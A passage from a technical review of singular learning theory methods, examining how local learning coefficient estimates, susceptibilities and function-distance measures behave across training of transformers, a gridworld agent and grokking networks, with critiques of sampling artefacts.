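Ji and colleagues used Pythia-1B because its makers released 154 training checkpoints. They divided the model into 144 components: 128 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and 16 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. For bracket matching, they first removed or altered components' outputs to find which ones carry out the computation, which gave them a mechanism to compare with the geometry.

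Under the usual settings, 160 steps of SGLD moved the weights by about 3 times their typical size with the smaller step size and about 7 times with the larger one. None of the 48 chains ended inside the region that Ji and colleagues defined, in which the model's predictions barely change. Most of the movement came from the injected noise, because the gradient term was hundreds of times smaller at each step.

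An earlier sweep, with nβ at only 1.77 and much weaker localisation, produced samples that were essentially broken models, so their loss was very little use for measuring the valley around the checkpoint. At the final checkpoint, the loss of the whole model rose from 1.38 to an average of 10.56 during sampling, close to the 10.83 given by guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens. With the gradient term removed entirely, the average was 11.59.

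This can also imitate opposing staircases. If the samples have about the same average loss C at every checkpoint, the estimate is nβ · (C − checkpoint loss), which rises whenever the checkpoint's loss falls. Across the 154 checkpoints, the correlation between the whole-model estimate and the negative of the checkpoint's loss was 0.99. The effect was strongest early in training, and from step 2,000 a constant C explained only 18% of the variation in one version of the task and 49% in the other.

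This false rise is nβ times the fall in loss, as in a descent to the floor, and it has the same cause. The estimator subtracts the checkpoint's loss from the samples' average loss, so any drop in the checkpoint's loss raises the estimate unless the samples' loss falls with it. Checking the samples' average loss alongside the estimate would show which term moved.

Tuning γ didn't solve the problem in Pythia-1B. Keeping the weights within 5% of their typical size would have required a γ of about 700,000, at which the loss had almost no influence on the samples. Ji and colleagues therefore drew small random changes to one component at a time, discarded those outside the permitted region, and weighted the rest by their loss.

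### What the estimate adds to curvature

Inside the permitted region, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. When each weight changed by 2.5% of its typical size, the average loss differed from the quadratic approximation by 0.04%. The approximation uses the Fisher information matrix, which here is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss that compares predictions with the checkpoint's. Ji and colleagues calculated the Fisher spectrum, the full set of curvatures, for every component at every checkpoint, and used it to calculate the soft count at any nβ/γ. When nβ/γ was 10,000, the non-quadratic part made up about 0.03% of the estimate.

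The count never levelled off, because the curvatures form a continuous spread with no gap between steep and flat directions. For ratios between 10,000 and 1,000,000, it grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in the ratio, and beyond that it grew faster. A single LLC value for such a component would have no clear meaning at these scales. The continuous spread also makes the test with several values of nβ harder to read in large models, because a real difference may grow about fourfold where the artefact grows tenfold.

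At low ratios, the estimate is just the Fisher trace (the sum of the curvatures) multiplied by a constant. At a ratio of 10, the rankings of the 144 components by the estimate and by the Fisher trace had a correlation of 0.997.

These results seem to conflict with those of Hoogland and colleagues, who found that curvature statistics missed three of the four stage boundaries that appeared in the LLC estimates of their regression transformer. But they used the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, which mostly reflect the steepest directions, while a soft count at high nβ also includes the many shallow ones. The trace and the soft count can behave differently even when both come from the same matrix. In Pythia-1B, changes in the Fisher trace of the bracket-matching components tracked changes in the effect of removing them, with a median partial correlation of 0.56, but the correlation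 was 0.09 for the soft count at a ratio of 1,000,000.

So the boundaries may have appeared in the LLC estimates because those estimates weight the curvatures differently, with no contribution from quartic or flatter directions. A straightforward check is to compute the soft count from the full spectrum of the regression transformer at the settings Hoogland and colleagues used. Ji and colleagues did this for components with up to 34 million parameters without writing out the matrix, and the regression transformer has only about 50,000. The check would need the Fisher matrix, since the Hessian of the ordinary loss can have negative eigenvalues away from a minimum.

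In theory, the LLC can still add information beyond the curvatures. Ji and colleagues prove that it equals half the number of constrained directions wherever that number stays constant around the checkpoint, so there the curvatures determine it. The LLC differs from this count only where the number changes, such as at the crossing point of x²y⁴ or on the branch where the loss is quartic. To show the difference, a measurement would have to start near such a point and reach far enough for the quartic term to matter.

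Some evidence suggests that samples from further away contain extra information. The SGLD estimates whose samples left the permitted region tracked the development of an internal variable, the distance back to the most recent unclosed bracket, with a median partial correlation of 0.46 across training. None of the local measurements showed a comparable link. But between adjacent checkpoints the correlation was only 0.02, so the estimates captured a slow trend and would help little in dating a sudden switch. These results come from one model on one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, the correlation between the local estimate and the effect of removing a component fell from 0.64 on the bracket sequences to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

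## Learning-coefficient curves in transformers, reinforcement learning and grokking

Researchers have plotted LLC estimates throughout training for small transformers, a reinforcement learning agent, and networks that learn arithmetic long after memorising their examples. An estimate can rise without the network switching singularities, so each curve needs checking before a rise is taken as evidence of a change of solution. Some estimates also fall during training, which is harder to explain.

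### From plateaus to stages

Hoogland and colleagues trained two transformers and divided each run into stages using only the LLC estimates. One is a two-layer language model with 3.4 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps at a constant learning rate. The other is trained on linear regression, where each sequence follows its own linear rule and the network has to infer the rule from at most eight noisy examples. This is a form of in-context learning, in which a network improves with examples in its input while its weights stay fixed.

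To find the stages, they fitted a smooth curve through the estimates, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero. Where the curve levelled off without turning, they accepted the flattest point if its slope was below a threshold. They note that the boundaries depend on the smoothing, the threshold and the spacing of the checkpoints.

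The method borrows from the theory of Bayesian phase transitions. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, with brief pauses before and after each one. But a learning-coefficient curve that rises and then falls must have zero slope where it turns, whether or not the run paused there, so a boundary placed at the peak doesn't prove that the run was near a critical point. Nobody has worked out the critical points of these transformers, unlike those of the toy model of superposition.

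After dividing the runs, Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes in what the networks had learned.

| Stage | Steps | Change in the network |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts each token from the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Starts using position; learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | First-layer heads start attending to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
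| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Predicts zero, the best guess without context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns from the examples in the sequence |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Many weights in the final normalisation layer shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The collapse spreads to earlier normalisation layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | No significant change found |

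An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Once the language model had induction heads, it predicted the later pieces of the name "Dursley" better if the name had already appeared in the passage. This ability developed gradually. The heads involved began to read from each other's outputs during LM2, before their attention or the model's predictions measurably changed.

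So the networks did learn new functions, but the rising estimates are weaker evidence that they switched singularities. At the sampling strength Hoogland and colleagues used, about 22, every fall of 1 in the loss could raise the estimate by as much as 22 with no change in the LLC. Stage LM1 starts near a loss of 8.5, which is what uniform guessing among the model's 5,000 tokens gives, and ends with the model predicting almost as well as is possible from the current token alone. Much of the early rise in the estimate could therefore come from the falling loss.

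Hoogland and colleagues report that most stages coincide with changes in structure and behaviour, and they call this preliminary evidence that degeneracy and development are linked. They don't claim that the stages are a series of switches between singularities, or that degeneracy and development are causally related. Five runs of each model with different random seeds went through the same stages, except that three of the language model runs had further divisions within LM5.

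### The stages where the estimate falls

The estimate fell during LM3. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between attention heads may be involved, but they did not study the stage further. The estimate also appeared to fall between steps 400 and 900 in a one-layer language model, which cannot contain the two-layer induction circuit, so a fall does not require that circuit.

Slow drift along a valley floor is a poor explanation for LM3. Under SGD, such drift takes about 1/η² steps, or a million at this model's learning rate of 0.001, but LM3 lasted 2,000 steps. Weight decay would shrink an unused weight by only about 10% in that time. The model used AdamW, a variant of Adam with separate weight decay, so the SGD estimate is only a rough guide. Still, if the run was moving along a valley floor, the floor probably sloped.

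The fall during LR3 and LR4 lasted much longer and came with a visible change in the weights. The network's last layer normalises a vector of 64 numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight, and combines the results into a prediction. Most of these weights shrank to nearly zero without weight decay or any other explicit penalty, and the prediction came to depend mainly on a handful of the 64 numbers. Performance kept improving on typical sequences but worsened on sequences with unusually large inputs.

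Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall, because the output no longer depends on many of the parameters. How much this affects the exact LLC is uncertain. A normalisation weight a and the output weight b that follows it affect the prediction through their product. The LLC is ½ for both (ab − 1)² and a²b², so when such a pair collapses, the multiplicity rises but the LLC does not fall.

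A real reduction would have to come from earlier weights that write to the 60 or so numbers the last layer does not use. Even those numbers affect the output slightly, because the normalisation divides by the spread of all 64. Many directions may therefore have become too shallow for the sampler to count, while the exact LLC hardly changed. Hoogland and colleagues similarly note that their arguments require weights to reach exactly zero, while in practice the weights only come close.

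At least three accounts fit LR3 and LR4:

- **Motion along one floor.** The LLC stays the same, but some directions become shallower and the estimate falls.
- **Motion to a more degenerate part of the same floor.** The LLC falls, which makes this a switch by the definition used here, although the network may compute the same function on its training data.
- **A switch to a simpler solution.** The network starts to make its predictions in a different way.

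The timing is consistent with drift. At the peak learning rate of 0.003, 1/η² is about 110,000 steps, and the two stages together lasted 280,000. The optimiser was Adam, so this is again only a rough comparison. Drift could also explain the worse predictions on large inputs. Such inputs are so rare in training that the loss barely constrains how the network handles them, so its predictions there could change a lot while the run stayed on the same valley floor.

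If these stages were switches between singularities, they would be hard to reconcile with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, because the loss and the learning-coefficient estimate fell together. Hoogland and colleagues note that one would not expect the posterior to concentrate on the less degenerate of two solutions with equal loss in the first place. They leave a full theoretical explanation of the falling stages as an open problem.

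The learning rate schedule could also have lowered the estimate. The rate rose steadily until step 250,000 and roughly tripled during LR3, which may have kept the loss further above the valley floor. But the estimate kept falling until about step 320,000, well after the rate began to fall. At this model's sampling strength of 67, a drop of 10 in the estimate would require the loss to rise by at least 0.15 relative to the floor while the total loss was still improving, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

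### Regret and the learning coefficient in a gridworld

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards, so there are no labelled examples from which to calculate the likelihood that a posterior needs. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* constructs a substitute by weighting each parameter setting w by

exp(−nβ·G_n(w)) · φ(w)

where φ is the prior and G_n is the regret estimated from n recorded episodes. The agent may have recorded an episode while following an earlier policy (its rule for choosing actions). Each episode's regret is therefore multiplied by the ratio of its probability under w to its probability under the policy that produced it.

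The paper's proof of the free energy formula for regret assumes that no possible episode does better than the best expected return from its starting position. This holds, for example, if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. At a suboptimal local minimum, the proof also requires a condition on the variance of the regret estimate, which one has to verify separately. The training plateaus are at suboptimal policies, so the formula is less well justified there.

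The experiment uses an 11-by-11 grid in which a mouse looks for cheese. In the main setting, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and can be anywhere in the other 60%. Reaching it after T steps earns a reward of 0.98^(T−1), so shorter paths earn more. The agent is a convolutional network trained with a basic policy gradient method, which makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward.

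The agent typically went through three phases. The table gives the average LLC estimate in each phase across 25 independently trained agents, with standard deviations in brackets. The regrets are for exact versions of the three policies and follow from the rules of the game, assuming episodes are long enough for the mouse to arrive.

| Phase | Behaviour | Regret | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
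| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 0.51 | 28 (6) |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 0.37 | 126 (47) |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 0 | 329 (85) |

The transitions therefore lower the regret by about 0.14 and 0.37, and raise the learning-coefficient estimate by about 98 and 203. The evidence that the agent changes its solution is stronger than it is for the transformers. There are only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate the exact regret and compare the agent's policy with each ideal policy in every arrangement. The policy stayed nearly the same for long periods and then changed quickly.

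The LLC estimates add less to this evidence than the size of the steps suggests. When the estimate is plotted against regret, a straight line through phases 1 and 3 gives 110 for phase 2, fairly close to the observed 126. If the samples had about the same average regret in every phase, a failure like the one in Pythia-1B, the estimate would depend only on the regret of each phase, and the three phases would lie on a straight line. Reporting that average would show whether this happened.

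In the Bayesian account, if we ignore the constant terms, phase 2 holds the most posterior mass at some sample size only if its LLC is below this line. The estimate is above it, so the posterior would pass directly from phase 1 to phase 3. But the gap of 16 is small compared with the variation between agents, so the data don't show whether the LLC is above the line. In training, agents always went directly from phase 1 to phase 3 when the discount factor was 0.99 instead of 0.98 and the cheese was placed at random in 60% or 70% of episodes.

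In every run, the estimate gradually fell during phase 3 while the policy and the regret barely changed. This is evidence that the estimate does not only track regret. The paper interprets the fall as SGD finding simpler representations of the same solution, which would be motion within a valley.

But the estimate may fall simply because the agent keeps approaching the same policy. If the network uses a softmax to turn its outputs into probabilities, as is usual, no finite weights give an exactly optimal policy. As the outputs grow, wrong moves become rarer and the regret surface becomes flatter in every direction that affects them. This would lower the estimate at a fixed sampling strength. Comparing different sampling strengths would help to separate these explanations, but the paper's main text doesn't do this.

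### Grokking as a change of basin

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* proposes that during grokking the network moves from a memorising basin with a high LLC to a generalising basin with a lower one, while the training loss stays close to zero.

The paper studies networks that add two numbers modulo a prime p, such as 53. The network has K hidden units that square their inputs, and no biases. It receives each number as p inputs, one of which is 1 and the rest 0, so a hidden unit has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing weights by 4 leaves the function unchanged. Each unit therefore has 3p − 1 directions that matter, and if all units contribute independently, the LLC is

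K(3p − 1)/2

This is the paper's formula for a solution reached by feature learning, in which the hidden units adapt to the task.

Earlier in training, the network is in a phase called lazy learning, in which the incoming weights barely change and the network fits the examples mainly by adjusting its outgoing weights. Treating the incoming weights as fixed leaves only pK parameters. The paper derives an LLC between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2 for this memorising solution, provided K is larger than 2p − 1 and much smaller than p².

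For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the values used in the main experiment, these formulas give an LLC between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorising solution and about 80,900 for the feature-learning solution. On their own, they imply that the LLC would rise, not fall, when the network generalises. The paper allows for solutions that use fewer distinct units, and for these it replaces K with the number of effective units. The generalising solution would have to use fewer than about a third of its 1,024 units for its LLC to fall below even the upper bound for memorisation.

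There are two further problems. First, the lazy formula counts only the outgoing weights, so the two formulas describe models with different numbers of free parameters. Second, there are 53² possible inputs with 53 outputs each, so the loss is a sum of 148,877 squares. At most that many directions can be constrained at an ordinary smooth minimum, but the feature-learning formula implies 161,792 constrained directions for this network. The paper presents the formula as a generic reference value and says that trained networks may have a lower LLC.

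The experimental curves support the proposed fall more directly. The researchers trained 100 networks with different seeds and estimated the LLC from the training data alone. On average, the estimate rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy climbed, while training accuracy stayed the same. The trace of the Hessian also peaked before generalisation and then fell, but it later rose while the LLC estimate kept falling.

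Height above the floor is a poor explanation for this decline. The sampling strength was 30, so a training loss 0.01 above the floor would lower the estimate by at most 0.3. The loss landscape around the checkpoint therefore did change, at least at the scale sampled. The absolute values mean little, because changing only the localisation strength and the sampler's step size altered the estimate for the same trained network by orders of magnitude. The paper recommends comparing only estimates made with the same settings.

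The averaged curves also don't show how fast each network changed. If each network switched suddenly but at a different time, the average over 100 runs would still decline smoothly. The abrupt jumps that Hennick and De Baerdemacker saw in grokking fit a sudden switch better than slow drift.

The classification also depends on which loss we consider. The training loss may stay nearly constant as the run moves from memorising to generalising solutions, and the paper describes movement within a low-loss landscape. The population loss falls steeply along the same path. The theory defines the LLC with the population loss, but the estimates come from the training loss, and the two losses can be very different for a memorising network.

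Lakkapragada also studied modular addition with p = 53, using 40% of the examples for training. He trained 500 networks, of which 168 grokked, and estimated the LLC before and after grokking. He then tested whether his toy-model hypothesis, which ties transition times to free energy, applied to the time to grok. The fitted line had the slope he expected but a low R², so the free energy change explained little of the variation in grokking time.

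This result is hard to interpret because his definitions conflict. He subtracts the later free energy from the earlier one and takes the difference to be negative, which would mean that free energy rises during grokking. But he describes it as falling. The test also ignores free energy barriers, as it did in the toy model.

Lakkapragada also mentions a result that weakens the link between memorising and a high LLC. On a sine-wave task, a wide ReLU network meant to represent memorisation had a lower LLC than a simple model built from waves, which was meant to represent generalisation. The two models had different architectures, so they were not two solutions of one network, but the result fits the earlier example in which a lookup table had a lower LLC than the identity function. He also credits a 2023 project by Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob with finding that the LLC of generalising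 modular-addition networks grows linearly with p. The LLC also grew linearly with p in the quadratic-network experiments. This growth does not show that a network's LLC falls when it starts to generalise.

### Checks on the curves

| Curve | Independent runs | Several sampling strengths | Descent to the floor before sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, Hoogland and colleagues | 5 | Not for the curve | No |
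| Regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues | 5 | Only to choose the settings | No |
| Gridworld agent | 25 | Not in the main text | Not in the main text |
| Quadratic networks | 100 | No, 30 throughout | Not reported |
| Modular addition, Lakkapragada | 168 that grokked | No | No |

A pattern that repeats across seeds is reliable, but it may still be a sampling artefact rather than a switch. Estimating the LLC at several sampling strengths would be most useful for LR3, LR4 and the gridworld's third phase, where the estimate falls although the loss or regret changes little. If some directions have only become shallower, the estimate would include them again at a higher sampling strength and the fall would shrink, whereas a fall in the LLC itself would remain.

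## Susceptibilities and distances between functions

The LLC estimate reduces a checkpoint to one number, which depends heavily on the checkpoint's loss. Researchers have also measured how a network responds to a change in its data, and the distance between the functions that two checkpoints compute. Both measures can detect changes in the network that barely affect the loss.

### The response to a change in the data

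In physics, a susceptibility measures how strongly a material reacts to a weak outside influence, for example how much its magnetisation changes in a small magnetic field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to neural networks in *Structural Inference*, with a small change in the data distribution as the outside influence.

Suppose we replace a fraction h of the data with data of another kind, such as computer code. Let L^h be the loss on this mixture, and let φ be any quantity that depends on the parameters. The sampler draws parameters near the checkpoint as it does for the LLC estimate, but with L^h as the loss. If ⟨φ⟩_h is the average of φ over these samples, the susceptibility is

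χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩_h/dh, at h = 0

The sampler weights each parameter setting by an exponential that contains −nβ·L^h. Differentiating this with respect to h brings down a factor of −nβ·ΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. The total weight also changes with h, and correcting for that turns the average of φ·ΔL into a covariance. Dividing by nβ leaves

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

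The covariance is over samples drawn with the original data, so one set of samples gives the response to any number of data changes without retraining the network.

Baker and colleagues study one part of a network, such as an attention head, by sampling only that part's weights and holding the others fixed. Their φ is the loss minus the checkpoint's loss. They also calculate a susceptibility for a single token in a single context by replacing ΔL with the loss on that token minus the average loss. Averaging these values over the new data gives the overall susceptibility.

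A negative value means that changes to the head that make the token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss, so the head probably helps to predict the token. Baker and colleagues call this expression. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict, which they call suppression.

With this choice of φ, the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which the component's LLC changes as the data change. This holds only if the checkpoint is a local minimum and remains one when the data change.

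### The response in a quadratic valley

The simplest case is a valley with a quadratic loss, in which φ and ΔL both change linearly with the weights. Let μ_i be the curvature in direction i. Let a_i be the rate at which φ changes along that direction and b_i the rate at which ΔL does. The samples are then Gaussian, with a variance of 1/(nβμ_i + γ) in direction i, so

χ = −Σ a_i b_i / (nβμ_i + γ)

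With nβ = 100, γ = 10, and every a and b equal to 1, a direction with curvature 1 contributes 1/110 to the response and a flat direction contributes 1/10. If these are the only two directions, the flat one supplies about 92% of the response, although it adds nothing to the LLC. Its share depends on the sampler's settings, since only the pull towards the checkpoint, set by γ, limits how far the samples spread along it. Raising γ to 100 lowers the share to 67%.

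A flat direction contributes only if the data change tilts the valley floor, which makes b_i nonzero. In the valley of (ab − 1)², changing the correct multiplier moves the floor sideways without tilting it, so the flat direction contributes nothing.

Unlike the LLC estimate, the formula does not depend on the checkpoint's height above the floor. Starting higher up the wall shifts the centre of the samples, but a covariance doesn't depend on the centre.

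This advantage disappears when φ is the loss, as it is for Baker and colleagues. The checkpoint's loss is a constant, so it still drops out of the covariance, but the loss is steeper higher up the wall, and the pull towards the checkpoint keeps the samples slightly to one side of the floor. The table shows the effect for one direction z with a curvature of 1, using the same sampler settings and ΔL = z + z²/2.

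| Checkpoint | Susceptibility with φ = z | Susceptibility with φ = loss | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the floor | −0.0091 | −0.00004 | 0.45 |
| 0.005 above the floor, on the positive side | −0.0092 | −0.00012 | −0.04 |
| 0.005 above the floor, on the negative side | −0.0090 | +0.00004 | −0.04 |

The susceptibility of the weight hardly changes, while that of the loss triples on one side and changes sign on the other. A run that descended from the negative side to the floor would therefore have a response that went from positive to negative and stayed negative, even though the run remained in one valley.

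The formula also fails if the curvature changes over the distance the samples cover or if a chain escapes to another region. Lowering the checkpoint to the floor before sampling is a sensible precaution for both susceptibilities and LLC estimates.

### A capability that moves between heads

Single components pose another problem, because their roles can change while the network computes the same function. Suppose that two heads add their outputs, so that the network multiplies its input by a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and the correct multiplier is 1. The loss is the squared error. At the start, the first head has weights (1, 1) and the second has weights (0, 0). A run can move along the valley floor until the two heads have exchanged weights, with the loss at zero and the LLC at ½ throughout.

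When φ is the network's output and nβ and γ both equal 100, the susceptibility depends on which weights we sample. If we sample only the first head's weights, a small increase in the correct multiplier raises the average output by about 0.8 times that increase at the start and by only 0.02 times at the end. If we sample all four weights, the response is about 0.8 at both ends. A component's susceptibility can therefore fall to almost zero, or rise from almost zero, as the network moves along the floor.

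Even the response of the whole network is constant along a valley floor only if the sampling strength nβ/γ is high enough. For the loss (ab − 1)² with nβ/γ = 0.1, the response of the product ab is 0.29 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and 0.95 at (10, 0.1). Both values approach 1 as nβ/γ grows. LLC estimates undercount weakly curved directions for the same reason.

### Susceptibilities over the course of training

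In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) tracked susceptibilities through the training of the two-layer language model whose stages Hoogland and colleagues had mapped. The model has 16 attention heads, so each token in its context has a list of 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The researchers plotted these lists at four points in training using UMAP, which places similar lists near each other on a flat map. They also averaged the susceptibilities over tokens of the same type.

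For induction patterns, in which a pair of tokens repeats earlier text, the average response was small and negative until about step 2,000. It then rose slowly at first and rapidly from some time before step 10,000. This matches the gradual growth of the connections between the heads involved. On the map, induction tokens separated from other tokens between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the share of their variance along the second main axis of the data rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

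The researchers also found a structure in the maps that they had not been looking for. From about step 1,000, the response to spaces and line breaks started to fall, and by step 9,000 some of these tokens formed a separate cluster. By the end of training, tokens that followed longer runs of spaces sat further out in this cluster, which suggests the model had learned to count spaces. The full mechanism is unknown. The overall layout was similar in four models trained from different random seeds.

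Wang and colleagues conjecture that changes in the pattern of susceptibilities correspond to specific changes in the geometry of the loss, but they do not test this against known singularities. A checkpoint's height above the floor should have less effect as the run approaches the floor, so it poorly explains responses that grow from almost nothing. The two-head example is harder to rule out for any one head, but the model's in-context learning improved during the stage when the induction heads formed, and only exchanging work between heads would not improve it.

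In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for similar structure in a trained language model of 14 million parameters. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and used an algorithm to group those with similar responses into 510 clusters, including one for "True" and "False" and another for logical connectives such as "therefore". Half of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal activity into separate, often interpretable parts. The clusters remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

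Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by splitting each token's susceptibility into a sum over patterns in the data. Each term is the product of two factors: how much the pattern accounts for the token, which depends only on the data, and how the model responds to the pattern. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. They expect the model's response to a pattern to be close to zero early in training and to grow once the model develops structure for that pattern. As evidence from the course of training, they cite the work on the small language model.

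On this account, a new cluster shows that the network has acquired a new sensitivity, but not whether it did so by leaving one singularity for another or by moving gradually down a sloping valley floor.

### Smooth decay and a change of sign

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on two simulated physical systems in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. In one of them, the data are 16-by-16 grids in which each site is occupied with probability h and a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top, which physicists call percolation. The training data mixed values of h between 0.35 and 0.6. They estimated how the expected loss at each h would respond to a small increase in h.

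Early in training, the response was negative for h below about 0.475, the middle of the range, and positive above it. The network did best near the middle, so moving the data towards it lowered the loss. The response then decayed towards zero at every h, which the researchers interpret as the network becoming calibrated across the whole range.

This smooth decay is consistent with a descent toward a valley floor. In the quadratic valley with φ as the loss, part of the response is proportional to the checkpoint's distance from the floor, so that part shrinks as the run gets closer. The learning rate also fell from 0.0005 to 0.00001 over the same run, so reduced bouncing may have contributed. But a run that had switched to a new singularity would also descend to the floor of the new valley, so the decay does not show that the run stayed in one valley.

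A second measurement isolated sites that must be occupied for a path to remain possible. The response was positive at every h, was larger at small h, and also appeared to decay. Hitchcock and colleagues therefore predicted that networks would learn percolation more effectively from grids with small h, and networks retrained with more of those grids did learn it faster. The experiment supports using susceptibilities to choose training data, but it does not test what can be learned from them about the loss landscape.

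In the other system, a transformer with about 430,000 parameters predicted the motion of 64 colliding particles in a box. The data change gave more weight to states with larger collision forces. When the sampler varied only the attention heads, the response was positive early in training and then quickly became negative, just as the loss on colliding particles fell rapidly. The learning rate was constant, so a scheduled cut in the learning rate cannot explain the drop.

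The network clearly gained a capability. It is less certain that it switched singularities, because descending from one wall of a valley can also turn a positive response negative. The response stayed flat when the sampler varied all the weights, but this does not show that the run stayed in one valley, since the other weights may have masked the signal from the heads. Hitchcock and colleagues also did not systematically check how their results depend on the sampler's settings. Repeating the measurement after lowering each checkpoint to the valley floor would show whether the sign change remains.

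### Tests against known stages

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that susceptibilities change at a switch, in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They studied influence, a susceptibility where the data change gives more weight to one training example and φ is the loss on another. A negative influence means the first example helps the network learn the second.

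Their theory considers a posterior split between two regions, U and V, with shares π_U and π_V. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j then has two parts. One is the average of the covariances inside each region. The other is

π_U · π_V · (difference in loss i between U and V) · (difference in loss j between U and V)

If both examples have a loss 0.5 lower in V, this second part is 0.0625 when the posterior is evenly split and 0.0025 when the split is 99 to 1. Influence should therefore often peak during a transition, most strongly for the examples on which the two regions differ most, and it can also change sign.

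A sampler held close to a checkpoint will often reach only one of the two regions, in which case the second part and the peak both vanish. The peak can appear only if the regions are close together, with no high barrier between them.

To test the predictions, Lee and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network to list the features of objects such as a dog, a sparrow and a pine. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2019 that such a network learns broad distinctions first, so it separates animals from plants before mammals from birds. The critical points of linear networks are also known. At each one, the network has learned some of the distinctions and not others, and all except the minima are saddles.

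The dog example at first helped the network learn about the sparrow, since both are animals. It became harmful once the network started to separate mammals from birds. Influence peaked when the network began to learn a new distinction. The influence curves were similar whether they came from an exact formula, sampling around the checkpoints, or retraining the network without the dog example. In another retraining experiment, the researchers removed examples for short periods, and the effect was largest when the removal coincided with the peak in influence.

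The sampled influence passed this test against known stages, but every stage in the test is a passage between critical points. The test doesn't include a run that moves a long way along the floor of one valley, so it cannot show how often influence would peak or change sign without a switch between singularities.

The valley of (ab − 1)² suggests how the two cases might differ when we retrain with slightly different data. Suppose we raise the correct multiplier slightly and, at each moment in training, divide the resulting change in ab by that increase. For the run that starts at (10, 0.2) and drops straight to the floor, this ratio rises smoothly to 1. For the run that starts near the saddle at (0.01, 0.01), it peaks at about 2.7 midway through the loss drop, then settles at 1. The larger multiplier makes the run leave the saddle earlier, and a small difference in timing has a large effect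 while the loss is falling steeply.

An overshoot that coincides with a loss drop therefore suggests an escape from a saddle. The test would not be conclusive, because in a network with many weights an ordinary descent could also overshoot if different directions push the response in opposite ways.

### Transformers that pass through ridge regression

Another approach is to compare what the network computes with known solutions. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which theory gives two such solutions. The setting is again in-context linear regression, now with 16 noisy examples per sequence and eight coefficients per rule. The researchers drew the rules, called tasks, from a fixed set of size M and varied M from 1 to 32,768. They also trained one transformer on an unlimited supply of new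 tasks.

One known solution is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. It is the best predictor when every sequence has a new task, and it works equally well on tasks the network has not seen. The other, a memorising predictor, averages the M training tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the examples so far. For any finite M, it is the best predictor on the training distribution, but it does badly on new tasks.

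The researchers trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps, all from the same initial weights. With up to 128 tasks, the trained networks behaved like the memorising predictor. With 362 or more, they behaved like ridge regression, and with 182 or 256 they ended up somewhere in between. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Their loss on new tasks fell and then rose, with its lowest point at step 2,570 for 16 tasks and step 14,700 for 128.

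### Joint trajectory PCA

Carroll and colleagues compared many training runs without deciding in advance which solutions matter, using a method they call joint trajectory principal component analysis (PCA). They gave every checkpoint the same 512 sequences, all generated from one task that belongs to every training set. Each sequence requires 16 predictions, so a checkpoint's outputs form a list of 8,192 numbers. They stacked the lists from 2,203 checkpoints of each of the 24 networks into one table and applied PCA, which finds the directions along which the lists vary most. Each training run is then a path through the space of these directions.

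They computed the map without the two ideal predictors, then placed them on it. The first direction mostly followed the fall in the networks' loss, and the second matched the difference between ridge regression and memorising. With few tasks, the networks' paths led straight to the memorising predictor. As the number of tasks grew, the paths bent further towards ridge regression before turning back, and with many tasks they ended at ridge regression. The third to fifth examples in a sequence contributed most to the second direction, which makes sense because the two predictors differ most when there are few examples.

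The map's two directions account for only 27.5% of the variation, so paths that meet on the map may be far apart in the full list of predictions. PCA also turns random walks into smooth curves with turning points, so a bend can appear where nothing meaningful happened. Carroll and colleagues trust these bends because the bends coincide with the lowest loss on new tasks. The map also looked different when they used only evenly spaced checkpoints.

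The researchers also directly measured how far each network's predictions were from those of each ideal predictor. One natural distance is the mean squared difference between two sets of predictions. The memorising predictor is the best possible on the training distribution, so a network's mean squared distance from it there equals the network's loss above the minimum and gives no information beyond the loss curve. The distance to ridge regression is more informative because it can distinguish a network that is close to ridge regression from one that has the same loss but works in another way.

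### A change of function with known ends

Carroll and colleagues use the free energy formula to explain the detour through ridge regression. If ridge regression has a higher loss but a lower LLC than the memorising solution, the posterior should favour ridge regression at small sample sizes and the memorising solution at large ones. With few tasks, the memorising solution should have a lower loss and a lower LLC, so the detour should disappear.

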